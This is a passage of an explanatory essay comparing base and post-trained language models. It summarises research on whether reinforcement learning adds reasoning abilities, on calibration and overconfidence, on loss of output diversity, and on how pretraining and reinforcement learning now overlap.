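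For example, suppose a base model solves one problem on 10% of attempts and another on 1%. Training raises the first rate to 90% and lowers the second to zero, so the average success rate rises from 5.5% to 45%. But with 256 attempts at each, the base model almost certainly solves the first problem and has a 92% chance of solving the second, which the trained model never solves.

Lucky guesses could inflate the base models' scores, so the researchers read the reasoning behind the right answers to the hardest problems. On a set of school mathematics problems, the base model produced at least one valid solution to 24 of the 25 they checked. It also gave fairly high probability to the solutions that the trained model wrote.

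In *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026), reinforcement learning raised a 4-billion-parameter model's single-attempt success on 120 competition problems from 10.0% to 19.3%. To find the tokens responsible, the researchers let the base model write each solution but used the trained model's token wherever the two models' top choices differed. Replacing about 4% of tokens this way raised the base model's success to 18.4%.

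Forcing the base model to begin with "Alright", as the trained model usually did, raised its score to 13.2%. But making it write "Wait" at fixed points, to imitate the trained model's self-checks, cut the score to 4.5%. The trained model had learned where to make particular choices, not just a habit of pausing. With 256 attempts, the base and trained models solved almost the same share of problems (61.6% and 61.4%), while the combination solved 67.5%. The combination's lead over the base model could be due to chance.

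The evidence that reinforcement learning can add abilities is clearest where researchers control everything the model has learned. In *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) pretrained small networks on artificial word problems that needed 2 to 10 arithmetic operations. Reinforcement learning did not increase the share of these problems that the networks could solve within 128 attempts. But reinforcement learning on problems with 11 to 14 operations did increase the share of harder problems they could solve, including those with 15 to 20 operations, which the base network almost never solved. A solution counted only if every step was right.

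The networks also needed some relevant pretraining. Reinforcement learning could extend their skills to a new context when problems set in that context made up 1% of the pretraining data, but not when they made up 0.1% or less.

*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that reinforcement learning creates new abilities by improving simple skills and combining them. Suppose a model gets each step of a solution right 60% of the time. A 20-step solution then succeeds about once in 27,000 attempts. If practice on shorter problems raises that rate to 95%, the 20-step solution succeeds 36% of the time. The same training can therefore be described as making an existing skill more reliable, if we look at single steps, or as adding a new ability, if we look at whole problems.

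In GRPO, a hard problem has no effect on the weights if all eight attempts fail, because every reward then equals the average and every advantage is zero. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, dealt with this by fine-tuning models on a stronger model's solutions to 20 such borderline problems before each of three rounds of reinforcement learning. The share of problems solved within 256 attempts rose by an average of 9.8 percentage points over the starting models, while ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5 points. The method includes teaching by example, which Yue and colleagues had already found to extend what a model can solve, so the gain doesn't show that rewards alone would do the same.

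On this evidence, reinforcement learning mostly makes existing abilities more reliable when pretraining has covered a task well, and it can build new ones from simpler skills when the task is slightly too hard for the model. These experiments used models with at most 32 billion parameters and far less training than the leading companies use. An improvement may come partly from something other than the content of the rewards, since Che and colleagues found that even random rewards made an agent more successful.

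### Confidence and variety

A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that, for example, about 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Paradox*, asked five base models and their post-trained versions 22,267 factual questions. Each post-trained version gave between 10 and 35 times as many wrong answers with at least 95% confidence as its base model did. For Llama-3.1-8B, that number rose from 38 to 596, and the average gap between confidence and accuracy grew from 1.8 to 26.2 percentage points.

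Part of the increase in confident errors came from the chat format. But three post-trained models still made 4 to 14 times as many as their base versions when both were given the same plain prompts.

The training signals help explain why. Suppose that, given the evidence, one answer has a 60% chance of being right and another has a 40% chance. Cross-entropy is lowest when the model assigns them those probabilities. But if a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, always giving the first answer earns 0.6 on average, while giving it only 60% of the time and the second answer otherwise earns 0.52. Reinforcement learning therefore pushes the model towards certainty. In one experiment in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026), reinforcement learning raised a model's average confidence from about 0.88 to over 0.98.

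Under this reward, "I don't know" earns nothing, so a guess is always at least as good. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) notes that most benchmarks have the same flaw. Training on human preferences doesn't necessarily help, because reward models often give confident answers higher scores whether or not they are right, according to research cited in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026). However, *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) restored good calibration by fine-tuning models again after reinforcement learning.

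Post-training also makes a model's answers more alike. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) generated 16 answers to each prompt with versions of Olmo 3, an open model, and measured how much the answers differed in meaning. Two versions trained with fine-tuning, preference learning and reinforcement learning kept 38% and 34% of the base model's variety. Versions trained with only reinforcement learning kept 93% on average. Most of the loss therefore came from the earlier stages, particularly fine-tuning on solutions written by just two other models.

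Some of the lost variety consisted of wrong answers. When the researchers compared only correct answers, 38% of the loss remained on short programming tasks and 83% on instructions about format. In creative writing, variety fell by 63%, yet a language model acting as judge preferred the post-trained models' stories to the base model's over 97% of the time. Each story may be better, even though someone who read many of them would find them repetitive. *Narrative Flattening* (2026) cites research that traces the recurring names and settings in such stories to preference data. *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* (2026) found that larger models were less varied than smaller ones only after post-training, so scale alone does not cause the narrowing.

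### Where the two kinds of training overlap

GPT-3's pretraining already involved human choices about which web pages to keep. Developers now often add a stage called mid-training, which Zhang, Neubig and Yue describe as training on higher-quality or instruction-formatted data, often still with next-token prediction. The Olmo 3 base model, for example, had 100 billion tokens of mid-training after 6 trillion tokens of pretraining. If a base model has trained on worked solutions and then solves a problem in some of its many attempts, it may have learned how from those solutions rather than from ordinary web text.

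Synthetic data makes self-supervised and supervised training even harder to separate. If a post-trained model writes a textbook and a new model trains on it, the new model's loss is ordinary next-token prediction. But the text reflects the answers and preferences people chose for the first model, so their labels still affect the second one.

Rewards can also replace the pretraining loss. In *Reinforcement Pre-Training* (Dong, Dong and colleagues, 2025), a model writes out some reasoning before it predicts the next token, and gets a reward of 1 if the prediction matches the real text. The text supplies the right answer, as in self-supervised learning, but the training method is reinforcement learning. This gives reinforcement learning a larger role than LeCun did when he compared it to the cherry on a cake.

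On tokens that were hard to predict, the trained model was right 23.8% of the time, compared with 20.4% for the original model predicting directly. Despite its name, the experiment started from a 14-billion-parameter model that could already reason step by step, rather than pretraining a network from scratch, and it used 4,428 mathematics problems with their solutions. The reward also favours naming the most likely token over giving accurate probabilities to all of them. *RLP* (2025) proposes a similar method that rewards reasoning during pretraining and works on any text, including web pages.

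### Which statements about GPT-3 still hold?

| Statement about GPT-3 | Base models | Current text assistants |
|---|---|---|
| It generates text by choosing one token at a time | True | Generally true |
| Its weights stay fixed while people use it | Normally true | Normally true |
| Nobody gave it chosen answers to learn from | True only without such data in pretraining or mid-training | False |
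| Training pushes its probabilities towards how often people write each continuation | True | True of pretraining only |
| Its own output did not affect the text it trained on | True | False after reinforcement learning |
| Its pretraining loss measures all the training it has had | True | False |

The fifth row matters most for the view of a language model as a simulator, because janus's argument that GPT-3 would not learn to steer its text relies on it. In reinforcement learning, the model's early tokens affect what it writes later, and the reward depends on the whole attempt. Training can therefore favour a token because of what it leads to, so it can produce goal-directed behaviour that pretraining would not reward. This doesn't settle whether a particular assistant has goals of its own.
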